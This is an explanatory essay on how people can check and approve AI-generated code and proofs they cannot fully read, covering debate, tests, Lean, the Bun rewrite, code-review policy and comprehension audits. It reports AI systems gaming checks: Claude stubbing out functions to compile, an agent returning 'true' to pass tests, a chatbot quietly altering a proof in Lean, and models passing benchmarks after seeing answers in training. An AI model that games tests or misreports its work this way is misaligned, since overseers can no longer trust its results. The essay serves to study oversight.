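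Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested such tricks on 369 people who read AI debates about detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or exploit first impressions. On average, the rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself.

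The experiment probably overstates the danger in two ways. The researchers changed one side's speeches but not its opponent's, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or complain about the jargon. They also kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. But the experiment could understate the danger in another way, because the researchers used known techniques and a model trained against human judges might find more effective ones.

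The order of speaking had a larger effect than the tricks. People were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A company can reduce this effect by having both sides write simultaneously and showing their arguments in different orders to different judges. People who cited physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This may be because more careful readers were more likely to mention evidence, but the result fits the login debate, where the manager did best by ignoring the eloquence and trying the phone.

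### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some work is beyond any one expert because it crosses several fields. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial answers.

Suppose an AI traces each of 400 faults in the shop's systems to one of four components: the website, the database, the email service or the payment system. Each component has its own engineer, who doesn't understand the other three. For each fault, the shop picks one component at random and asks its engineer whether the fault lies there. About 100 answers will be "yes", which reveals the true cause, and the other 300 or so will be "no", which rules out one component.

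Now suppose the AI blamed a ruled-out component in 30 of those 300 cases. It was certainly wrong in those cases, but it must have been wrong in others too. Whenever the AI is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong components, and the engineer has ruled out one of the same three at random, so the engineer will have ruled out the AI's choice only a third of the time. The 30 visible errors therefore imply about 90 errors in all, and the AI's accuracy is about 210 out of 300, or 70%.

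In general, if there are *K* possible answers and the AI avoids the ruled-out one in a share *q* of cases, then:

*estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)*

Here *q* is 270 ÷ 300 = 0.9, which gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Someone who took the 90% at face value would greatly overestimate the AI.

A "no" gives much less information than the true cause. With four options and an accuracy of 70%, about 3.9 "no" answers provide as much precision as knowing one true cause, so 300 are equivalent to knowing about 78. The 95% margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, or seven if the company also uses the 100 "yes" answers. More options make each "no" less informative. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it would take about 71 "no" answers to match one true cause.

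The method assumes that every question has exactly one right answer on a fixed list and that each specialist covers one option. The company must also choose the specialist at random, and the specialists must be right. Each wrong "no" that contradicts a correct AI answer adds three errors to the estimate. Yin and colleagues discuss ways to allow for mistaken or uncertain specialists, but their experiments generated the partial answers from answer keys instead of asking specialists. This tests the mathematics but not whether a cardiologist can reliably say "not the heart".

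The larger limitation for a reviewer is that the estimate is only a track record, so it can't settle whether today's diagnosis is right. Much work also doesn't come as a list of options. The login system, for example, has ten or more decisions, and several could be wrong at once.

### Parts that experts dispute, and parts that fail together

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to relying on splitting or debate. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, co-invented debate. They discuss the plan to have AI systems do safety research and assemble the evidence that the next AI system is safe, but both objections apply more widely.

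One objection is that some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Amplification and debate assume that a person can give clear and correct answers to the smallest questions. In the login example, whether email is safe enough to carry login links depends on how often thieves get into customers' inboxes and how much inconvenience is worth accepting to keep them out. Someone could estimate the first, but splitting the second further won't produce a fact that settles it.

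Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether the parts are easier in safety research. They are easier in the case of the emailed links. The manager couldn't have said whether the links were secure, but is well placed to weigh a customer's inconvenience against a stated risk. Splitting was useful because it separated a technical question from a business decision, even though that decision remains debatable.

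The other objection is that errors in different parts may be correlated, as they are when reviewers share blind spots, so someone who combines parts that look correct becomes far too confident. Suppose five reports each conclude that the login system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. All five will be misleading only once in 100,000 times if those chances are independent, but perhaps one time in ten if the reports rest on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with AI researchers than with human ones, because copies of a model share their training and can produce so many reports that nobody can trace how their errors are connected.

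Bowkis and colleagues mention partial remedies, such as mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another, or having the AI condense a large body of research into a few results that people can examine closely. Neither has been shown to solve the problem. In most fields, people also find mistakes when they build on the work, and its makers can then correct them. Bowkis and colleagues worry about AI safety because the first serious mistake there could be catastrophic.

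The manager can at least ask what the five reports have in common before counting them. If all five come from tests on a copy of the system, the engineer should compare that copy with the real one, because a sixth report based on the same copy would add very little.

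## Checking by tests, machine-checked proofs and trial runs

The manager settled the debate about stolen login tokens by opening a link on a phone, which took two minutes and required no knowledge of code. Tests, comparisons with an older system, machine-checked proofs and trial runs similarly check what the finished work does, or whether each step of a proof obeys fixed rules, so nobody has to follow how the AI reached the result. Companies that ship code no person has read rely heavily on these checks. But a person still has to understand some part of each check, and a reviewer who overlooks that part can end up with strong evidence for the wrong claim.

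### Testing examples and testing rules

The simplest kind of test tries one example. For instance, whenever the code changes, a program can repeat the manager's check that a used link no longer works. An AI can write the program, but the manager has to know what should happen in the example. A pass covers only that example. The server might reject a used link that someone reopens after logging out, yet accept the same link in a second browser tab.

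A property test checks a rule that should hold in every case of some kind. A program generates hundreds or thousands of cases at random and looks for one that breaks the rule. Two property tests for the login system could be:

1. However customers request links, open them, wait and open them again, no link logs anyone in twice, or more than fifteen minutes after the server sent it.
2. Take any customer's address and any address that belongs to no customer, typed with any mixture of capitals, spaces and accents. The page shows the same message for both.

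To test the rule about links, the program generates sequences of actions, such as requesting two links, waiting nine minutes, opening the older one, waiting another seven minutes and opening both. It moves the server's clock forward instead of waiting. To test the rule about addresses, it tries odd spellings, and it might find that a customer's address followed by a space produces an error page that never appears for a stranger's address. After a failure, many tools search for a shorter case that still fails, which the manager can repeat by hand.

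The manager needs to judge whether the rules are right and sufficient, but doesn't need to work out what should happen in each of a thousand sequences. A server that never let anyone in would satisfy both rules, so the manager should also include an ordinary example of a customer logging in successfully. Somebody must also know what kinds of cases the program generates. If it only opens links one at a time, it will miss a bug that lets two simultaneous clicks both succeed.

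### Comparison with an existing system

If a trusted system already does the job, the reviewer can check whether the new one gives the same results. The old system supplies the right results, so nobody has to specify them.

The developers of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript and TypeScript code, used a version of this method in May 2026, when Claude translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the original had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and that the work took 11 days from start to merge. Sumner, who created Bun and directed the translation, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product.

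Many of Bun's earlier bugs came from mistakes in handling memory, such as releasing the same piece of memory twice. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, rejects many such mistakes automatically. But the translation added about a million lines, and someone still had to find out whether the new Bun did what the old one did:

| What Sumner checked | How | What could escape |
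|---|---|---|
| The new version behaves like the old one | Bun's existing tests, with over a million separate checks on each of three platforms listed | Behaviour that nobody had written a test for |
| Each piece of new code is sound and matches the original | At least two AI reviewers for each change, told to look for reasons why it was wrong | Flaws that the writer and the reviewers are both likely to miss |
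| The AI reviewers are doing their job | Sumner looked at whether they caught differences, and read much of the code beside the original | Flaws in the code that Sumner did not read |
| The code handles memory safely | Rust's compiler | Mistakes in "unsafe" blocks, about 4% of the code, where the compiler guarantees less |

The existing tests could run on either version because the team had written them in TypeScript. Sumner merged the new version only after every test passed on all six platforms, with none deleted or skipped, and confirmed that the tests were really running.

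The weaker checks were easier to satisfy without doing the work. When Sumner asked Claude to make every part of the program compile, Claude took this to mean replacing the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. Some workarounds had suspiciously long comments defending them. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

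By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, features that worked before the translation but not after it. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the original program checked a condition and, as part of the check, added a file to a list. The Rust translation included that line in the version developers used for debugging but not in the version users received. Developers therefore saw the feature working when it was broken for some users, which is why a reviewer should test the version that users will get.

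Another regression came from a temporary number that Claude had left in the code. It lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects. A third regression made Bun crash when it read certain text files with an odd number of bytes. A property test could have found the crash if its author had thought to generate such files.

Nineteen known regressions are few for a program of this size, which supports comparing a translation with the original as a way to check work too large for anyone to read closely. But the method depended on years of work on the original and its tests, and it treats the original's mistakes as correct. For example, the translation copied an error that could make the program reach one place past the end of a list. Sumner also reports that the new release fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig version.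 Each fix is a difference from the original, so someone has to know which differences the company wants.

The login system has no trusted original to compare it with, because the old one used passwords. The company can still compare the parts that should stay the same. For example, a customer who logs in by link should see the same orders and saved addresses as before.

Where no original exists, a rule as simple as "the program never crashes" can still be useful. Since the translation, Bun's team has continually fed generated input to the parts of Bun that read files, a method called fuzzing. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes. Checking only for crashes requires almost no knowledge of the right output, but it misses wrong output that doesn't cause a crash.

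### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs for other mathematicians, who fill in the small steps themselves. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes the definitions, theorem and proof precisely enough for a computer to check. A small part of Lean called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms (statements assumed without proof) or results it has already checked. The check is the same whether a person or an AI found the proof. An author can leave a gap by writing the word "sorry", or can assume something convenient as a new axiom, but Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, and a reviewer should ask for that list.

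The kernel doesn't check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. Suppose the engineer asks an AI to prove that no expired link logs anyone in. If the formal definition sets expiry at fifteen hours instead of fifteen minutes, Lean will accept a proof that no link older than fifteen hours logs anyone in. If a mistake in the definition means that no link ever counts as expired, the theorem is true of any server, because there are no expired links that could log anyone in.

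Someone must therefore read the formal statement and every definition it uses, and confirm that they express the original claim. This can be much less work than following the proof. For the login system, the definitions would also have to describe how the server and the database behave. The proof would cover only what the definitions describe, so it would not cover an attack by a thief who can read a customer's email.

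### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the published manuscripts into 372 families of related results. If one mathematician took a week to check each manuscript, checking them all would take nearly fourteen years.

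Lean could greatly reduce that work, but only for results that someone has translated into it. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the translated share at about 42% of the main results. Specialists still have to check the written arguments for the rest. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and accepts that some of the unformalised results could contain errors.

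According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, so it would have been a mistake to count the three papers as separate evidence. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

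Independent checking remains partial. OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but the panel has not endorsed the findings. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results that have no Lean proof. His view seems sensible, but it is one expert's expectation, and a reader can't use it to determine whether any particular manuscript is right.

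A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write the faulty argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors without saying so and returned a proof that Lean accepted.

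Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, and published a paper with a Lean proof. One claim in the paper is that four extra derivatives of a function are enough to control a quantity, but the matching Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but they object that it doesn't verify the paper's intermediate steps. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

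Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Hansen also thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem. The mismatch matters a great deal to a mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's intermediate results, because that result may have no machine-checked proof. Someone who needs only the final theorem can largely ignore the mismatch after confirming that the formal version states the theorem correctly.

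Lean also can't check whether a theorem is new, important or worth understanding. Mathematicians still have to judge that, and badly written manuscripts make it harder. Infobae quotes one mathematician who dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI slop, although another found that those he looked at did a better job of citing earlier work.

### Tests that fail good work and pass bad work

A failed test may mean that the test is wrong. One of Bun's tests fed the program a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and passed only if the program reported an error instead of crashing. The Rust version used memory more efficiently and read the file without an error, so it failed the test. Sumner could recognise that the failure reflected an improvement because the test's purpose was clear. A reviewer who didn't know why the test existed might have told the AI to restore the error.

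SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for AI coding systems, shows how common this can be. It gives systems real problems from open-source software and uses tests to check their solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A test of the login page would have the same flaw if it required the exact words "Check your inbox" and failed a page that says "Check your email".

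The audited problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark and were selected because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the rest. But about 82 of the 500 problems, or one in six, would have flawed tests even if none of the unaudited ones did.

The same benchmark could also overstate a model's ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could pass without working out a solution. It stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. Kadam (2026) reports in *Beyond Passing Tests* that the leading system had reached 97% by September. If the tests had not changed, that system failed only about 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 with flawed tests. That is easier to explain if the system had seen the expected answers, although some of those tests may accept the most obvious solution.

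Bad work can also pass sound tests if they weren't written to measure security or readability. Kadam, who reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, describes an earlier benchmark in which researchers successfully attacked about half of each model's programs that had passed tests of ordinary behaviour. On another benchmark, built from real software projects, today's leading agents wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten tasks.

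A project's maintainers have to keep its code working for years, so they may reject a change that passes every test if it is hard to follow, duplicates existing code or ignores the project's conventions. Much AI-written code has such problems. Kadam cites one study in which automatic tools found problems of style or maintainability in 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions, and another in which AI agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from open-source projects. The ChatGPT figures are several years old, and the problems a tool flags are only a rough guide to what a maintainer would reject.

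Adding an automatic analyser's warnings to the list of tests doesn't solve the problem, because a measure of quality loses some of its value as a check when the AI can see it and work towards it. Kadam had models revise their code to reduce these warnings. The number of warnings fell, but an AI judge rated the code lower for every model tested. The review also found fixes that cleared an analyser's warnings but didn't satisfy human reviewers.

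### What 300 successful runs establish

A trial run tests the whole system under something like real conditions. Suppose the company tries the login 300 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be:

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%*

A higher failure rate would make such a result even less likely, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. After *n* runs without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. With 50,000 logins a month, a failure rate just under 1% would still lock customers out almost 500 times a month.

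This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble later use. Three hundred logins by one employee on one laptop are close to a single trial repeated 300 times. Suppose 5% of customers have employers whose email scanners use up login links. A trial with 300 randomly chosen customers would include about 15 of them and would almost certainly reveal the problem, but 300 trials by the shop's own staff might never show it. If the 120th run fails and the AI repairs the code, the count has to start again because the earlier successes came from a different program.

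A failure rate is even less informative about attackers, because they look for the one request that works and repeat it instead of trying links at random.

### Gradual release with a way back

The most realistic trial uses real customers, so companies often release a new version to a few of them and expand only if nothing goes wrong. Bun's team offered the Rust version to volunteers as an early release before making it the standard one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switched to the new Bun in June 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer, confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his own copy of the tool. Sumner reports that the tool started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed. With so many users, this is good evidence against frequent, visible failures, but weak evidence about failures that users can't see.

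For the login system, the company could offer links to 1% of customers and count how many fail to get in, ask for a second link or contact support. The manager can understand these figures, but someone has to decide in advance which results would stop the release and who would act on them. Someone must also confirm that the company can restore the old login page. It can't simply do so if the new version deletes customers' passwords, so it should keep the passwords, stored as hashes, until the trial is over. Restoring the old page also won't undo the theft of a customer's data, so a gradual release is better suited to finding inconveniences than security flaws.

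### Flaws that leave no trace

Some flaws don't change what the program does, so no test of its behaviour can detect them. If the AI wrote a second login component instead of reusing the company's existing one, customers would see no difference. Problems would arise later, when someone fixed a fault in one component and forgot the other. Tests based on a mistaken request also miss the mistake. For example, if the request is for single-use login links, the tests can pass even though email scanners may open the links and use them up before customers click them.

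Other flaws do change what the program does, but only for an input that nobody will try. Suppose one line of the code lets anyone into any account if they present a particular secret 128-bit token. A program that tried a billion random tokens a second would need more than 10²¹ years to have an even chance of finding it. The login would pass its examples, its property tests and a year of use by customers, but an engineer who read that line would see the problem in a minute.

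## Deciding whether to approve, and auditing those who do

The manager has tried the links, the engineer has read part of the code, a review agent has commented on the change and the tests have passed. The code could still contain the line that accepts a secret token. Someone must now decide whether customers may use the system, without knowing everything that matters about it.

That person needs power over the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, lists four things without which approval becomes largely a formality: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a means of changing what happens. The manager isn't deciding anything if the company will launch on Monday whatever the manager finds.

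### Five decisions open to the reviewer

A reviewer who has reached the limit of their competence can do more than accept or reject the work:

| Decision | When it makes sense | In the login example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve with stated gaps | What remains unknown could do only minor or reversible harm | Nobody has measured whether reply times reveal who is a customer |
| Narrow the task | The company can do without the part that nobody can judge | Remove the visitor-statistics script from the login page |
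| Call in an expert | Someone available can judge the question, and a mistake would cost more than their time | The engineer reads how the server generates and stores tokens |
| Limit the release | Problems would show up in use, and few people would suffer before they did | Offer links to 1% of customers for two weeks |
| Refuse | A mistake could do serious, lasting harm, and no other decision reduces the risk enough | A company with no engineer keeps its passwords |

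A stated gap has to be specific enough for the next reader to decide whether it matters, such as "nobody has measured the login page's reply times" rather than "not fully reviewed". This shop sells mostly to teachers, and a stranger who learned from the reply times that a teacher shops there could do little with the information. An addiction clinic with the same login page would have to close the gap first.

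Narrowing the task is often the easiest choice, because it leaves the reviewer with fewer questions to answer. Once the statistics script is gone from the login page, nobody needs to know whether it could read the token in the page's address. The company could go further and buy its login system from an established supplier, but then it would have to judge the supplier, mostly by its track record.

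The engineer can settle four of the five decisions that the manager can't judge. The fifth, reply times, would take a day to measure properly. The engineer should also read every line of code that can log someone in, because one of them might accept a secret token. The engineer then has to say exactly what they read, or the manager may assume the approval covers the whole system.

A limited release protects the other customers only if the server refuses links for their accounts. Otherwise a thief who found a flaw could enter any account from the first day, even though the company had shown the new page to only 1% of customers.

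Refusing approval doesn't imply that the work is bad, and it has drawbacks. The shop would keep using passwords, which customers reuse and thieves steal. But the old system has been in use for years and the shop knows most of its problems, so keeping it is reasonable when nobody can judge the replacement.

The company can also combine these decisions. A written approval for the login system might read:

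> Version 14 of login by emailed link is approved for 1% of customers for two weeks. The product manager checked on a laptop and a phone that a link stops working after fifteen minutes, that it works only once and only in the browser that requested it, and that the page shows the same message for known and unknown addresses. The security engineer read every line that can log a customer in, including the code that generates and stores tokens and the code that writes the web address into each link. The engineer also confirmed that the login page sends nothing to other sites and that the server refuses links for customers outside the trial. A review agent examined the whole change, and its two comments led to corrections. We do not count the absence of other comments as a check. Nobody has measured whether reply times reveal who is a customer, tested two clicks at the same instant, or found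 out how many customers have email scanners that use up links. No person has read the 600 lines that lay out the page and the email. The product manager will look at the figures every morning and restore the password page if more than 2% of customers who request a link fail to log in, or if any customer reports a login they did not make. Any change to the login code needs a new approval. The product manager has signed for what customers see, and the security engineer has signed for the code listed above.

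### The dispute over human review

Some companies would not let the engineer read the code at all. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the rules of an AI team at StrongDM, a security software company. One rule is "Code must not be reviewed by humans", and another forbids people from writing code.

McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, gives a history of the ban more than an argument for it. It began as a hunch, after the team noticed that, starting with a version of Claude released in October 2024, long coding tasks tended to build up correct work instead of errors. Ordinary tests were not enough, because the agent passed narrow ones by writing code that always returned "true". The team therefore wrote scenarios, each describing what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase, where the agent could not rewrite them.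 The team measures success by the share of runs through these scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. It also built working copies of outside services such as Slack and Okta, which handles logins. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies and test failures that would be dangerous to try on the real services. StrongDM reserves human effort for specifying what the software should do and correcting the system as a whole.

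Hidden scenarios are a good defense against an agent that games its tests, and few companies test this heavily. But McCarthy publishes no figures on defects or break-ins, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works. The satisfaction score is also a poor guide to security, because it is based on users who want the product to work.

By contrast, Newman and colleagues say guidelines from OWASP and Debian require human review of every pull request, for security and human responsibility. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* notes that coding agents can now run commands, install packages and submit code, and that many developers let them act without asking, with the developer's full permissions. A misled agent can then do nearly anything the developer could.

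Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, gives more weight to responsibility. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) put eight proposals to a vote in August, and Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) list options ranging from banning AI contributions to accepting them for Debian's own work. According to Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, the adopted text allows AI but leaves contributors responsible for what they submit, and expects them to understand, review and test it. This is milder than requiring a second person to review every change, which the passage Slashdot quotes doesn't do. Stricter guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department, calls for a human approval step before AI output can merge code, and a second reviewer for security-critical parts, which would include a login system.

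*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests on GitHub and found that 40.1% of those written by agents were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

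Either rule can fail if a company applies it literally. The product manager could satisfy a requirement for human review by approving token storage that they don't understand. A ban on human review would stop the engineer from looking for the secret token. StrongDM's approach is most convincing where failures are visible and reversible, and OWASP's where one hidden flaw is enough for an attacker. One hidden flaw could be enough in the login system, so the engineer should read the parts that decide who gets in, but requiring someone to review the page layout would add little.

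### Who takes the blame

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects to StrongDM's ban on different grounds, arguing that the ban inverts how we assign responsibility for what software does and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. If nobody wrote or read the code, it is unclear who should answer to a customer when a thief gets into their account.

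Requiring a signature may only supply someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that a person can end up accountable for an automated system that they could not understand or control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A nominal overseer can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and the organisation that built it. If the manager signs for the whole login system and a thief later exploits the token storage, the company can say that a person approved it. The written approval described above makes this harder, because each person signs only for what they checked and the company can see what nobody checked.

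The job itself may also be badly designed, so someone who fails at it isn't necessarily careless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that someone using an AI agent has to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, judging the agent's choices, assessing whether its steps are safe and foreseeing the consequences. Developers mostly measure whether the agent finishes the task quickly and accurately, and treat human oversight as a separate matter.

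### How much an approver has to understand

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum level of understanding called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. An overseer meets it if they can check more than whether an output looks plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when the work has gone beyond safe limits and someone else must step in. Strength in one of these abilities doesn't make up for weakness in another. Overseers need not be able to do the work by hand. A developer could forget a programming language's syntax and still meet the threshold, provided they could reason about what must always be true of the system and how it might fail.

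Lin and colleagues want organisations to test this regularly without AI help, since a person who can explain the code only by asking the AI won't be able to explain it when the AI is wrong. For software, they suggest having people diagnose a deliberately inserted bug or trace the causes of a past incident. If the overseers do poorly, the organisation should redesign how they work with the AI, change the human role (for example, by adding a second reviewer), or give the responsibility to people who can handle it. Until then, Lin and colleagues argue, accountability belongs with whoever set up a job that nobody could do properly.

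They also claim that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding falls below a certain point, because routine work hides the loss until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment that shows a threshold and don't say where it lies for any job. The studies of skill loss through AI use are equally consistent with a gradual decline. An organisation can still set a pass mark without a natural threshold, as driving examiners do, but it has to justify the mark.

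### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues turn the principle into a procedure with consequences. Their comprehension audits, proposed in October 2026, are meant for the leading AI laboratories. They test the people who directed a piece of work and accepted its results:

1. Independent auditors with expert knowledge choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it without telling the people responsible.
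2. The auditors call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps ninety minutes. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.
3. The auditors grade the team as a whole. For each important aspect, at least one person must show that they understood it when the team approved the work.
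4. The result is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. A failure halts the release of everything that depends on the contribution until the team has put the problem right. Repeated failures can cost a unit its authority to release anything.

The team can appeal, but the halt stays in force during the appeal. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the field knows.

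Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases. In the first, a team has built a tool that runs many experiments and automatically passes the best-scoring model to other teams. The team lead describes the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the lead answers that the tool leaves it out. In fact the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails, although people had reviewed every pull request and all tests had passed.

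In the second case, an engineer saw a strange result, ran the test again under different conditions and reported only the second run. When questioned, the engineer admits there was no good reason to leave out the first. The team still passes, because the engineer understood what they had done, and the auditors recommend more careful analysis. An audit checks whether anyone is able to notice and fix mistakes, so it can pass a team whose work is wrong. The company still has to review the work separately.

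At the shop, an auditor might ask what happens if a customer clicks a link twice at the same instant. If the engineer answered that nobody had tested it and explained what would probably happen, that would be a much better sign than a confident wrong answer. The manager wouldn't need to understand hashing as long as the engineer did.

### How many audits to run

Auditors can examine only a sample. Suppose a share *f* of all contributions would fail an audit. One chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance *p* of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Solving for *n* gives:

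*n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)*

If 10% of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding at least one, *n* is ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.9, or 43.7, so they need 44 audits. Bodkin and colleagues give these figures:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

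The reasoning is the same as for the 300 trouble-free logins. If all 44 teams pass, the laboratory can be 99% confident that fewer than 10% of its contributions would fail. To be as confident that fewer than 1% would fail, it would need 459 audits, all passed. Bodkin and colleagues budget about 1,000 hours of auditors' time for a pilot of 22 audits, or about 45 hours each. At that rate, 44 audits would take about 2,000 hours and 459 about 21,000. The method is therefore suited to detecting a loss of understanding only when it is widespread.

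The formula assumes that auditors choose contributions at random and that one result doesn't affect the chance of another. Auditors who checked 44 contributions by the same team would learn little about the other teams. They can find problems sooner by choosing work that looks risky, such as work that received few comments, but they can't then use the formula to estimate how common failures are. Bodkin and colleagues suggest choosing some contributions at random and some by risk.

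The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 70%, a true share of failures of 10% looks like 7%, and they need 64 audits instead of 44.

### Objections to the audits

Contributors might study the work just before the audit meeting or rehearse answers that an AI wrote for them. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unexpected follow-up questions and records of what people knew when they approved the work. These should catch most bluffing, although a team that expects audits could prepare for every release. That would defeat the audit only if the preparation was shallow, since the audits are meant to encourage people to study their work thoroughly before releasing it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

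Auditors may also hesitate to fail a laboratory that pays them or controls their access. The proposed remedies are a board that oversees the auditors and, in the strongest version, compulsory audits by a firm the laboratory doesn't choose. No law requires this yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit independent evaluators, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. A laboratory that feared losing its lead could weaken or drop the audits.

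Elish's warning applies here too, because individual engineers could take the blame in an audit for a company's decision to automate too much. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the team answers collectively, that managers may not punish anyone for the result, and that the organisation is responsible for the remedy. This is a sensible design, but colleagues will still know whose answer halted the release.

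Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI reviewers don't remove the need for human understanding. They say nobody has shown AI review to be adequate by itself, so people should keep the ability to judge until someone does. This argument is reasonable for AI laboratories, where a flaw can spread into later models, but less convincing for a page layout that the shop can correct in an afternoon.

The scheme's largest weakness is that nobody has tried it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with two full-time auditors and no power to stop a release. They would count it a success if, among other things, auditors who graded separately agreed at least 90% of the time. They accept that if the pilot found no gaps in understanding, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had missed the gaps. A pilot could distinguish between these explanations by also auditing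 a few people on work they had never seen, much as planted flaws test a reviewer.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. It doesn't cover the login system, which is ordinary software even though an AI wrote it.

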